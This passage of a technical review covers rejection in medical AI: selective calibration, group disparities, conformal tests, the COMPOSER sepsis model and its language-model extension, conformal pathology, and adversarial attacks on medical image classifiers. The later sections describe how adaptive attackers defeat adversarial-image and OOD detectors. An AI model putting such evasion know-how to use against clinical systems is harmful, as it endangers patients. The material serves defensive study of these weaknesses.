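A low-confidence answer can still be useful. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. "No cancer" is probably the right answer, but a doctor would want to know about the 30% risk. A confidence rule might reject this prediction as too uncertain, even if the 30% estimate is accurate.

Their alternative, selective calibration, requires the stated risks to be right among accepted patients:

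$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = \alpha,\; g(X) = 1) = \alpha$$

Here *f*(*X*) is the stated risk, and *g*(*X*) is 1 if the system accepts the case. Suppose a model's stated risks are accurate for scans from one type of scanner but 20 points too low for scans from another. Rejecting every scan from the second type would make the stated risks for the remaining scans calibrated, whether high or low. In practice, the scans with inaccurate risks aren't labelled, so the second network has to predict which they are from the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual each scan is.

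For lung cancer, the team trained this network on 6,282 scans from a US screening trial, repeatedly varying the mix of the trial's 33 hospitals to simulate a move to a new hospital. They tested it on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. A plain confidence rule accepted mainly patients with very low predicted risk and rejected a disproportionate share of those who later developed cancer. Selective calibration also rejected too many of these patients, but the imbalance was smaller.

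An accepted risk estimate of 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the doctor tell whether the patient will develop cancer. The method therefore suits a system that reports risks better than one that must answer yes or no. Accepted estimates can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups of patients, a problem that Fisch and colleagues leave to later work.

### Groups that rejection can leave behind

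*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested rejection on five image and text datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. One dataset had 156,848 chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated.

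Average accuracy improved in all five datasets as the system rejected more cases, but accuracy for the worst-served group did not always improve. In a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, that group's accuracy fell steadily. In the chest X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system rejected half of all cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups widened.

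Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Rejection removes the cases with margins closest to zero. The figures below are for three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, when the system rejects every case with a confidence below 1 on this scale:

| Average margin | Accuracy before rejection | Accuracy after rejection | Coverage |
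|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| +0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The group that starts at 60% accuracy improves, but by less than the group that starts at 84%. The group that starts below 50% gets worse, because most of its confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that this happens for a broad family of symmetric distributions. The proof doesn't cover the chest X-rays, because the worst group's margins were asymmetric.

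They also compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but spread them evenly across groups. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst-served group, so rejection added to the disparity.

Their partial remedy was to retrain the models before adding rejection, using a method called group DRO that minimises the error in whichever group has the highest. Accuracy for the worst-served group then rose consistently as the system rejected more cases, although a small gap remained for chest X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training data, so someone must already know which shortcut to look for. Fisch and colleagues note that later researchers have built fairness requirements into the rejection rule itself.

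A widening gap among answered cases doesn't show whether patients are worse off. In the invented example, the two weaker groups also have more of their cases rejected. That could help them if a good doctor reads those cases promptly, or harm them if rejection means a long wait. Jones and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the answers and left the drawbacks of rejection and unequal coverage to future work.

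## Conformal rejection and a sepsis model that reports "indeterminate"

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits how often a system's accepted answers are wrong. A conformal test instead guarantees a limit on how often the system rejects a case from the same source as its reference cases. The test works with any score of how unusual a case is, including the distances that OOD detectors use.

### How a conformal test works

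The developer sets aside a reference set of *n* cases that played no part in training and gives each one a strangeness score *s*. When a new case arrives, the software counts how many reference cases are at least as strange and calculates a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose there are 199 reference cases and 5 of them are at least as strange as the new patient. The p-value is then 6/200, or 3%. A hospital that rejects every case with a p-value of 5% or less would reject this one.

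If the new patient comes from the same source as the references, that patient is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the strangeness ranking. The hospital rejects patients in the ten strangest places, so it wrongly rejects such a patient 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad or the scores don't follow a bell curve. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the general result for scores without ties: the chance of a p-value at or below any limit *β* is at most *β* and more than *β* − 1/(*n* + 1).

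The guarantee doesn't cover how many bad inputs the test catches. If the scores were random numbers, the test would reject 5% of good inputs and 5% of bad ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore stresses the choice of score.

The 5% is also an average over all the reference sets the developer might have drawn. As Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, different patients' p-values are not independent, because the software compares every patient with the same references. With 199 references, the actual rate of false rejections at one hospital could easily be from about 3% to 8%.

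The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new case and the reference cases is equally likely. A new scanner, a different population, a change in how common the disease is or an attacker who chooses the input can break this assumption. Repeated measurements are a less obvious problem, and *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* warns that treating several coughs from one person as separate cases can make the guarantee misleading.

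A rejection test is partly meant to detect such changes, so a high rejection rate at a new hospital can be a useful warning. But the 5% limit no longer applies there, so the test might reject half of the hospital's patients, including many whom the model would have assessed correctly.

### How COMPOSER decides to reject

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. COMPOSER, a model developed at UC San Diego, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour, or reports "indeterminate" if the patient's data is too unfamiliar. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe the model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

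The model uses 40 variables, such as heart rate, lactate and age. Its first layer shrinks older measurements towards the average. Before training, a day-old measurement keeps 54% of its distance from the average, and training adjusts this separately for each variable. The next layer compresses the record into a list of 40 numbers, *H*.

COMPOSER compares this list with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The strangeness score is minus the sum of a case's similarities to all the others:

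$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert \, \lVert H_j \rVert}$$

The p-value for each set is the share of its references that are at least as strange as the new case. (COMPOSER omits the 1 that the standard formula adds, which makes little difference with a large set.) The system rejects the case only if the p-value is at most 0.05 for both sets.

Suppose each set has 200 references. If 7 of the septic references are at least as strange as the new patient, the first p-value is 0.035, which is too low. If 30 of the non-septic references are at least as strange, the second is 0.15, which is high enough for the case to pass. A separate part of the model then estimates the patient's risk of sepsis, which could still be high even though the case passed on the non-septic references.

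Cosine similarity ignores a vector's magnitude, so the strangeness score would not change if an error multiplied all 40 compressed numbers by ten. Softmax similarly ignores any constant added to all the raw scores.

COMPOSER's test also lacks the usual conformal guarantee, because its references are not a random sample. The developers tried different limits on how much data a reference could be missing and how badly the model could have misjudged it, then kept those that scored best on a measure that favours catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms. With random references, the test should have rejected no more than about 5% of non-septic hours among new patients from the same hospital. It rejected at least 13.6% in all six groups of patients, including two randomly held out at the hospital where the model was trained. The 0.05 is therefore better understood as a tuned setting than as an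 error rate.

### Fewer false alarms

The 2021 study used data from 515,720 patients in intensive care and emergency departments at UC San Diego and Emory University Hospital. It tested the model on about 423,000 of them and trained it on the rest. COMPOSER rejected about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic ones. A rejected patient often gets an answer an hour or two later. In the median group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic hours rejected.

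Shashikumar and colleagues report 77–85% fewer false alarms than baseline models. The main baseline was an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. These are the results at Emory, which supplied no training data:

| | Baseline | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care** | | |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 23.0% | 24.3% |
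| **Emergency department** | | |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| Specificity | 82.1% | 94.7% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13.0% | 13.4% |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, the first row means about six false alarms an hour for the baseline and fewer than one for COMPOSER. But this is hard to reconcile with the third row. If false alarms fell by 85% and the share of alarms that were correct barely changed, the number of correct alarms must have fallen by almost as much. That is impossible, because COMPOSER caught 79% of the septic hours and the baseline can't have caught six times as many. The two rows are probably based on different ways of counting alarms. Based on specificity, false alarms fell by about 70%, which is still a big improvement.

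Results were more mixed against a commercial sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. In intensive care at UC San Diego, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's model. In the emergency department, the false-alarm rates were almost equal (0.047 and 0.050 per patient-hour), and 36% of Epic's alarms were correct, compared with 21% of COMPOSER's. But COMPOSER warned earlier there, a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's model.

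None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rejection. The baseline network also lacked COMPOSER's adjustment for old measurements, and Epic's model was a different product. Rejection could account for the whole improvement over the baseline only if nearly every rejected non-septic hour would otherwise have caused a false alarm. A better test would run COMPOSER on the same patients with and without rejection.

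### Fewer deaths, for uncertain reasons

UC San Diego began showing COMPOSER's alerts to nurses in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, 1,152 of whom arrived in the five months after the launch. Of these later patients, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, so the estimated benefit was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives.

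The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. That prediction is plausible because the five months included the winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse, but it depends on the model's adjustments being right. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and there was no comparison group from the same months. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) add in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* that staff may have acted differently because they knew they were being observed.

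This study can't isolate the effect of rejection either, because it compares having the whole alert system with not having it. Rejection can't detect sepsis, so it could save lives only indirectly, by sparing nurses enough false alarms that they take the remaining alerts seriously. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts a month each and left only 5.9% unacknowledged. These results fit that explanation, but any system with few alerts might have had similar results.

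Rejection may also have had a drawback that the study did not measure. Nurses saw an alert only when the risk score passed a threshold, so an "indeterminate" hour probably looked the same to them as a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how users should treat the two differently. They suggest, among other things, recommending more laboratory tests when missing data caused the "indeterminate" result.

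### Reading the notes when the score is uncertain

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a newer version that gathers more information when a prediction is uncertain. If the risk score is above 0.75, the system sends an alert as before. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model Mixtral 8x7B searches the doctors' notes for about 50 signs and symptoms. A calculator uses these to rank 19 possible diagnoses, such as severe sepsis, heart failure and pancreatitis. The system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

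When a score falls in this range, the language model reads the notes because the risk is near the alert threshold. An "indeterminate" result instead means that the conformal test rejected the case because its data is unfamiliar.

The team ran the system silently for six weeks in 2024 on 754 emergency visits. They also tested a simpler version that uses the notes to estimate only the likelihood of sepsis:

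| | COMPOSER | With notes, sepsis only | With notes, 19 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 25.1% | 36.3% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.0086 |

The last column is too favourable because the team counted right and wrong alarms by different rules. An alarm for a patient with sepsis counted as right if sepsis was among the top five diagnoses, but an alarm for a patient without sepsis counted as wrong only if sepsis ranked first, so a false alarm could go uncounted. The simpler version doesn't rank diagnoses, so its 41% reduction in false alarms is a safer estimate. The sensitivity figures also leave out patients with sepsis whose scores never rose above 0.5, because the study included only patients whose scores did.

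In *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, Shashikumar and Nemati replaced Mixtral with the much smaller Llama-3 8B in the simpler version. It performed about as well, with a false-alarm rate of 0.019 and sensitivity of 68.7%, at about a fifth of the hourly computing cost.

The hospitals switched to COMPOSER-LLM for live alerts in August 2024. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, the share of alerts to which clinicians responded "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the change was not statistically significant. The abstract gives no figures for deaths.

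The share of alerts dismissed fell after the switch, but the number dismissed may have risen from about 35 a month to about 50. The abstract reports 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the switch and 1,978 in the eight months after it, so the monthly total nearly doubled. These counts may be incomplete, because Boussina and colleagues reported 235 alerts a month in the first five months alone.

### Prediction sets in prostate pathology

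Conformal prediction can also test each possible diagnosis instead of the input. The software measures how unusual the case would be if each diagnosis were true, and keeps the diagnoses that score below a set threshold.

Suppose a model gives a biopsy a 30% probability of cancer. Of 199 reference biopsies with cancer, 19 were given a probability of 30% or lower. Counting the new biopsy as well, the p-value for cancer is 20/200, or 10%. Of 199 benign references, 39 were given a probability of 30% or higher, so the p-value for benign is 40/200, or 20%. If the permitted error rate is 5%, both diagnoses stay in the set, and the system passes the biopsy to a pathologist. If it is 15%, only "benign" stays, and the system reports it. For exchangeable cases, the set leaves out the true diagnosis no more often than the permitted error rate. Researchers call the share of sets that include the true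 diagnosis "coverage", but here coverage still means the share of cases that the system answers.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, used this method on prostate biopsies, with a permitted error rate of 0.1%:

| | Ordinary biopsies | Rare tissue types |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 794 | 179 |
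| Errors without conformal prediction | 14 | 44 |
| Errors with it | 1 | 3 |
| Passed to a pathologist | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |

The result for ordinary biopsies is excellent, but the study's 366 references with cancer and 471 without were too few to guarantee an error rate of 0.1%. With the standard formula, the lowest possible p-value is 1/367 (0.27%) for cancer and 1/472 (0.21%) for benign, so the software could never have ruled out either at the 0.1% level, and every biopsy would have gone to a pathologist. Olsson and colleagues instead describe their p-value as a simple proportion, which can be zero. The real guarantee for cancers is then about 0.27%, which is close to the observed rate of one missed cancer among 354.

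For the rare tissue types, the paper reports that errors fell from 25% to 2% of all 179 biopsies, or from 44 to 3. But the system answered only 36 of them, so its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answered, was 8%. It answered only two of the benign samples that resemble cancer, and called both cancer. Making 3 errors is still much safer than making 44, but pathologists would have to read four out of five of these biopsies.

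In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) cite this study as a misuse of the method. They object that the guarantee covers all sets together, including those with both diagnoses, which can't be wrong. With a 10% error rate, 80% of cases could get a right answer, 10% a wrong one and 10% both. But it's also possible that 90% get both and 10% get a wrong answer, so every definite answer is wrong. They recommend methods that directly control the error rate among accepted answers, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's does.

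The objection matters less when the permitted error rate is very low and the system answers most cases. If at most 0.27% of all cases are wrong and the system answers 78% of them, its selective risk is at most about 0.35%. The objection matters much more in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), whose model predicts early birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. Close to 90% of the prediction sets contained the true outcome, as intended, but 72.7% contained both outcomes and so could not be wrong. All the errors must therefore have been among the 27.3% of cases with a single answer, which means more than a third of those answers were wrong.

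### When the new cases are different

Olsson and colleagues also tested the system on biopsies from other scanners and laboratories, and the error rates exceeded the permitted ones. A statistical test could detect the problem from 49 biopsies for a new scanner and from 10 or 12 for a new laboratory and scanner, so a hospital could check for it before relying on the system. In tests on lymph-node images, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the guarantee failed at new clinics but held again after they recalibrated with 1,000 labelled images from those clinics. It also failed when they changed only the proportion of images with tumours.

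A guarantee that holds on average can fail for particular patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in two databases, one covering 82 US hospitals, and grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement. With one threshold for everyone, the share of prediction sets containing the true outcome was an average of 3–8 percentage points above or below the 90% target in whichever group was further from it. Separate thresholds for each group reduced this gap to 2–5 points.

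Much of that gain disappeared when the team looked at the 82 hospitals one at a time, and for one of the three models the separate thresholds did worse. One reason is that a low error rate at one hospital can offset a high one at another in the average. If 85% of sets contain the truth at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the average is exactly 90%, but the first hospital has a 15% error rate instead of the promised 10%.

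Prediction sets are also unreliable at detecting OOD inputs. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested three networks trained on cervical smears. When they showed the networks images of bone marrow, all three should have produced larger sets to reflect the uncertainty, but only one did. Adding noise to the smear images also enlarged the sets for only one network, and not the same one. The sets depend on the model's own probabilities, so a network that is confident about bone marrow will produce a small set. A test like COMPOSER's, which compares the input itself with reference cases, at least doesn't depend on the model being unsure of its answer.

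## Detecting adversarial medical images

An adversarial image looks unchanged to a person but gets a different answer from the model. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual definition. If *y* is the correct answer for a genuine image *x*, then an altered version *x̂* is adversarial when

$$f(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon$$

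Here *f* is the model, *d* measures how far apart the two images are, and *ε* is the largest change allowed. *d* is often the largest change to any single pixel. Several of the studies below allow a change of about 0.004 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is one step in an image with 256 greys.

Plausibility gates are likely to let adversarial images through, so researchers have built detectors that classify images as genuine or altered. They have also tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for this task, on the theory that an altered image will produce unusual activations in the network.

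### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full knowledge has a copy of the model, including every number it learned in training. One with partial knowledge might know only what data the developers used. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) consider full knowledge realistic because an attacker can buy a commercial product and extract the model from it.

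Keeping a model secret gives limited protection against adversarial images. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) tested attacks on models for detecting diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. Attackers with full knowledge of the models cut the accuracy of all three to 0%. Without access to the models, they cut accuracy to between 0.01% (eye photographs) and 37.9% (skin photographs). People could not see the changes to the images in either case.

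An attacker who knows the model perfectly may still not know that a detector is also checking the image, whereas an adaptive attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both. Most good results for detectors come from tests with unaware attackers, and most bad results come from tests with adaptive attackers.

### Detectors against unaware attackers

Some detectors have identified adversarial medical images very accurately. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) used three medical image datasets to test detectors that rely on a model's internal features. Detectors that used these features directly had an AUROC above 98% against every attack tested. On everyday photographs, leading detectors often had an AUROC below 80% against some of the same attacks.

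*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) offers an explanation for why altered medical images are easier to detect than altered everyday photographs. In a model that chooses between two diagnoses, ordinary attacks all push the features in much the same direction, and the features of medical images move further than those of everyday photographs. The altered image's features end up well outside the range of genuine ones, so a detector can easily find it.

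Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) compared five detectors on cancer images in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*. Two were networks trained directly on genuine and altered images, and three were simpler classifiers that took features as input. The table gives the accuracy of one detector of each type against one attack, at two sizes of alteration. Half of the test images were genuine, so guessing would score 50%.

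| | Image-trained network, change of 0.004 | Same, 0.008 | Random forest reading features, 0.004 | Same, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 99.2% | 99.3% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Mammograms | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| Brain MRI | 85.8% | 88.4% | 70.9% | 97.9% |

Larger changes were easier to detect, which Joel and colleagues find reassuring because smaller changes do less damage to the diagnosis. But a change of 0.004 was enough for another of their attacks to cut the MRI model's accuracy from 92.4% to 7.65%, and the image-trained network misjudged 10% of the images in that test.

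The feature-reading detectors did much worse here than in the 2019 study, especially on mammograms. One possible reason is that their features came from a separate network. An attack designed to disturb the diagnostic model may leave fewer traces in a network it did not target.

### Five medical defences against adaptive attackers

Levy and colleagues rebuilt five published defences for medical imaging and attacked each one twice, first with the attack its designers had used and then with one adapted to the defence. They kept the changes as small as in the original papers. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system:

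| Defence | Genuine images | Attacked, no defence | Defended, original attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based detector (chest X-ray) | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Several models averaged (lung CT) | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Noise removal (chest X-ray) | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra network layers (chest X-ray) | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Detector plus hardened model (chest X-ray) | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
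| Detector plus hardened model (retinal scans) | 99% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The feature-based detector learns the normal spread of features in the network's last hidden layer and flags images that fall outside it. Its AUROC was 96.9% against the original attack and 0 against the adaptive one. An AUROC of 0 means the detector rated every altered image as more normal than every genuine one. This is possible because real patients' images vary around the average, and an attacker can place an altered image closer to the average than any of them. Any cut-off strict enough to catch a single altered image would also reject every genuine one.

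The most robust defences kept only 14–23% accuracy, far too low to be useful. The 22.9% was on a yes-or-no question (whether an X-ray shows any disease), where a coin toss would be right half the time. The noise-removal defence was claimed to stop only attackers with partial knowledge, so Levy and colleagues tested it against an attacker with no access to the model itself, and accuracy still fell to 3%.

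Only two of the five defences are detectors. The other three try to make the model answer correctly despite the alteration, so they are less relevant to rejection. Levy and colleagues had to substitute a different network in two of those three, because the published designs worked poorly on genuine images. The result for the extra layers is especially doubtful, because under the original attack the X-ray model did worse with that defence than without it. The results for the two detectors are more convincing, because the team first reproduced the designers' own findings.

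An attacker may not need to know which detector is in use. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* tested an attacker who knew the diagnostic model and expected some check for unusual features, but had no details of that check. The study ran the attack against six detectors on eye photographs, chest X-rays and brain CT scans, with changes of one grey level. Most detectors had started with an AUROC near 100%, but none stayed above 82.3%. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell to 4–33% on eye photographs, 0–22% on chest X-rays and 0% on brain scans.

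The same study shows why surviving one adaptive attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Four earlier adaptive attacks had left the Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 64–87% on eye photographs, but the new attack cut it to 6.4%.

### General OOD detectors under attack

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors do no better, although the main tests used everyday photographs rather than medical images. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 of them against attacks meant to fool only the classifier, not the detector, and judged the performance of all 16 inadequate.

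Detectors based on the model's output did worst in some of these tests. On a large set of photographs, one standard attack reduced the AUROC to 4% for maximum softmax probability and 0.1% for the energy score, although it was not designed to evade either detector. The attack made the model so confident in its wrong answers that both detectors rated the altered images as more familiar than the genuine ones. A Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 99.95% against the same attack but only 49–53%, about the same as guessing, against two others.

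Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the detectors directly. The detectors had to separate two sets of small images showing different kinds of object, and the attacker could change each pixel by one grey level. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 98% to 41%, and that of maximum softmax fell from 94% to 27%. The most robust detector was relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts how unusual an image is compared with the training data as a whole. Its AUROC fell from 97% to 72%. A vision-language model that compared each image with written class names did worst, falling from 95% to below 10%.

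Fort also reversed the attack, making a familiar picture look unfamiliar to the detector. In a hospital, someone could use this to make a system refuse good scans. This could delay care or lead staff to switch the detector off, though it would not cause a wrong diagnosis.

### A noise test from 2026

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) detects altered medical images by adding faint random noise to each image and checking whether the model's answer changes. Noise barely affects the answer for a genuine image, but it can disrupt a carefully designed alteration and move the answer back towards the correct one. For example, if a model gives an X-ray a 3% probability of pneumonia and the noise raises it to 4%, the image is probably genuine, but if the noise raises it to 70%, someone has probably altered the image.

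The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median and flags the image if the change exceeds

$$\theta = 2 \cdot \text{std}(t)$$

where *t* is the change that noise causes in genuine images. On average, across three networks, three types of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI and eye photographs) and four attacks, it caught 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. These figures leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer, which is reasonable because a failed attack does no harm. In a separate test on chest X-rays that included failed attacks and images the model had misread from the start, it flagged 86.1% of the attacked images.

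As with OOD detectors, most of the flags would still be false alarms if attacks are rare. More seriously, the paper says nobody can design an adaptive attack against the method, but reports no attempt to do so. The record of a very similar method gives reason to doubt this claim. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) also detected altered images by how a model's scores change under noise, and its test caught 99% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate on small everyday pictures. Later that year, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacked the test with full knowledge of how it worked. It then caught at most 2.2% of altered images, even at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

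Hosseini and colleagues next trained a new detector on the images that had evaded the old one. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker adapted again. A detector trained this way over many rounds caught 2.9%. The 2026 detector uses a different rule and different images, so it might resist adaptive attackers better, but this is untested.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

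A detector calculates a score from the pixels, just as the diagnostic model does, so it can be wrong in the same way. An adaptive attacker needs only one image that the model misdiagnoses and the detector accepts. Detectors usually test for a side effect of known attacks, such as unusual features or sensitivity to noise, and a new attack can often change the diagnosis without producing that side effect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed how to bypass ten detectors and concluded that altered images need not have the supposed telltale signs.

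Suppose a system with a detector is robust up to a distance *ε*, meaning that it answers correctly on a genuine image and either rejects or answers correctly on every altered version within *ε*. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that such a system can be used to build a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every alteration up to *ε*/2.

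The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the original system on the image *x̂*, which may be altered. If the system accepts the image, the classifier gives the system's answer.
2. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the system accepts, and gives the answer for that one.

Suppose *x̂* is an altered version of a genuine image *x*, at most *ε*/2 away. The search must find something, because *x* itself is within range and the system accepts it. Whatever image *x*′ the search finds, its distance from *x* is limited:

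$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The system is robust on every input within *ε* of *x*, so if it accepts *x*′, its answer must be right. A system that can safely reject images altered by up to eight grey levels can therefore be turned into a classifier that correctly reads images altered by up to four.

After years of work, researchers know roughly how good the best robust classifiers are, so they can use the proof to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, none of them medical. Twelve had reported results that implied a classifier far better than any then known. One claimed 75% accuracy for changes of up to 2.9 on a scale that combines the changes to all pixels. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, where the best real classifier had 30%. None of the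 papers claimed such a breakthrough. More likely, their tests did not include a strong enough attack, and other researchers did later break several of these detectors.

The argument has limits:

- **Computing time.** The search in the second step would take impossibly long for a real network. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a good detector. It only shows that one would imply a very slow but very robust classifier. Tramèr doubts that slowness makes the problem easier, because a shortage of training data seems to hold back robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power, but nobody has proved this.
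- **The measure of distance.** The proof needs a measure for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for visible patches stuck onto an image, the number of adjoining pixels they cover, does not qualify.
- **The worst case.** The result concerns detectors that withstand every possible alteration up to a given size. A detector can still be good at catching particular attacks.

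Detection also has the advantage of covering changes twice as large as classification does. Defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit this pattern closely. On a standard set of small pictures, the best guaranteed accuracy for a classifier was 39% for changes of up to four grey levels, while a detector's was 37% for changes of up to eight.

Tramèr's check casts doubt on the results of the 2026 noise test. With one of the three networks, the chest X-ray model misclassified 6% of genuine images, and the detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of genuine images and missed 0.9% of altered ones. Even if none of these errors overlap, the system handles about 91% of images correctly under changes of up to 0.01. If that held for every possible attack, it would imply that a classifier could, without any special training, be about 91% accurate under changes of up to 0.005, almost matching the model's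 94% on genuine images. It seems much more likely that a stronger attack would beat the detector.

### Closed networks and digital signatures

One could object that an adaptive attacker with full knowledge is an unrealistic opponent for a hospital. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* argues, for another field, that failing against such an attacker shows the limits of a detector's protection but doesn't make the detector worthless. It might still stop someone who uses a ready-made attack without knowing about the detector. Whether that justifies the false alarms depends on how common these less informed attackers are, for which there are no good figures.

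Levy and colleagues point out that an outsider who wants to alter a medical scan must first get into the hospital's network, whereas the author of a malicious program controls the file that a virus scanner will check. They therefore think hospitals should put more effort into encrypting traffic and updating systems than into detectors.

A closed network only partly protects against adversarial images. More than 500 healthcare organisations reported data breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people, and researchers have broken into image archives both over the internet and on site. Most breaches involve reading or stealing data, though, which is easier than altering a scan before the model analyses it. A closed network also can't stop a clinic from altering its own scans to get an insurer's approval, because the clinic already has access to them.

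Their other proposal is a digital signature, which can prove that nobody has changed an image since the scanner produced it. The scanner calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the whole file, encrypts it with a private key that only the scanner holds, and attaches the result to the image. Before analysing the image, the AI software decrypts the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hash and compares the two. If anyone has changed even one pixel by one grey level, the hashes will differ. An attacker can't make a valid signature for the altered image without the private key.

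Checking a signature avoids the weakness that Tramèr describes, because it doesn't depend on what an alteration looks like or how it affects the model. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them, but they protect a patient only if the AI software checks them.

A signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not that it was accurate at that point. Someone who controls the scanner could alter an image before the scanner signs it, or scan one patient under another's name. Legitimate compression or resizing also changes the hash, so every system that does this would need to check the old signature and add its own.

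### Whether radiologists notice

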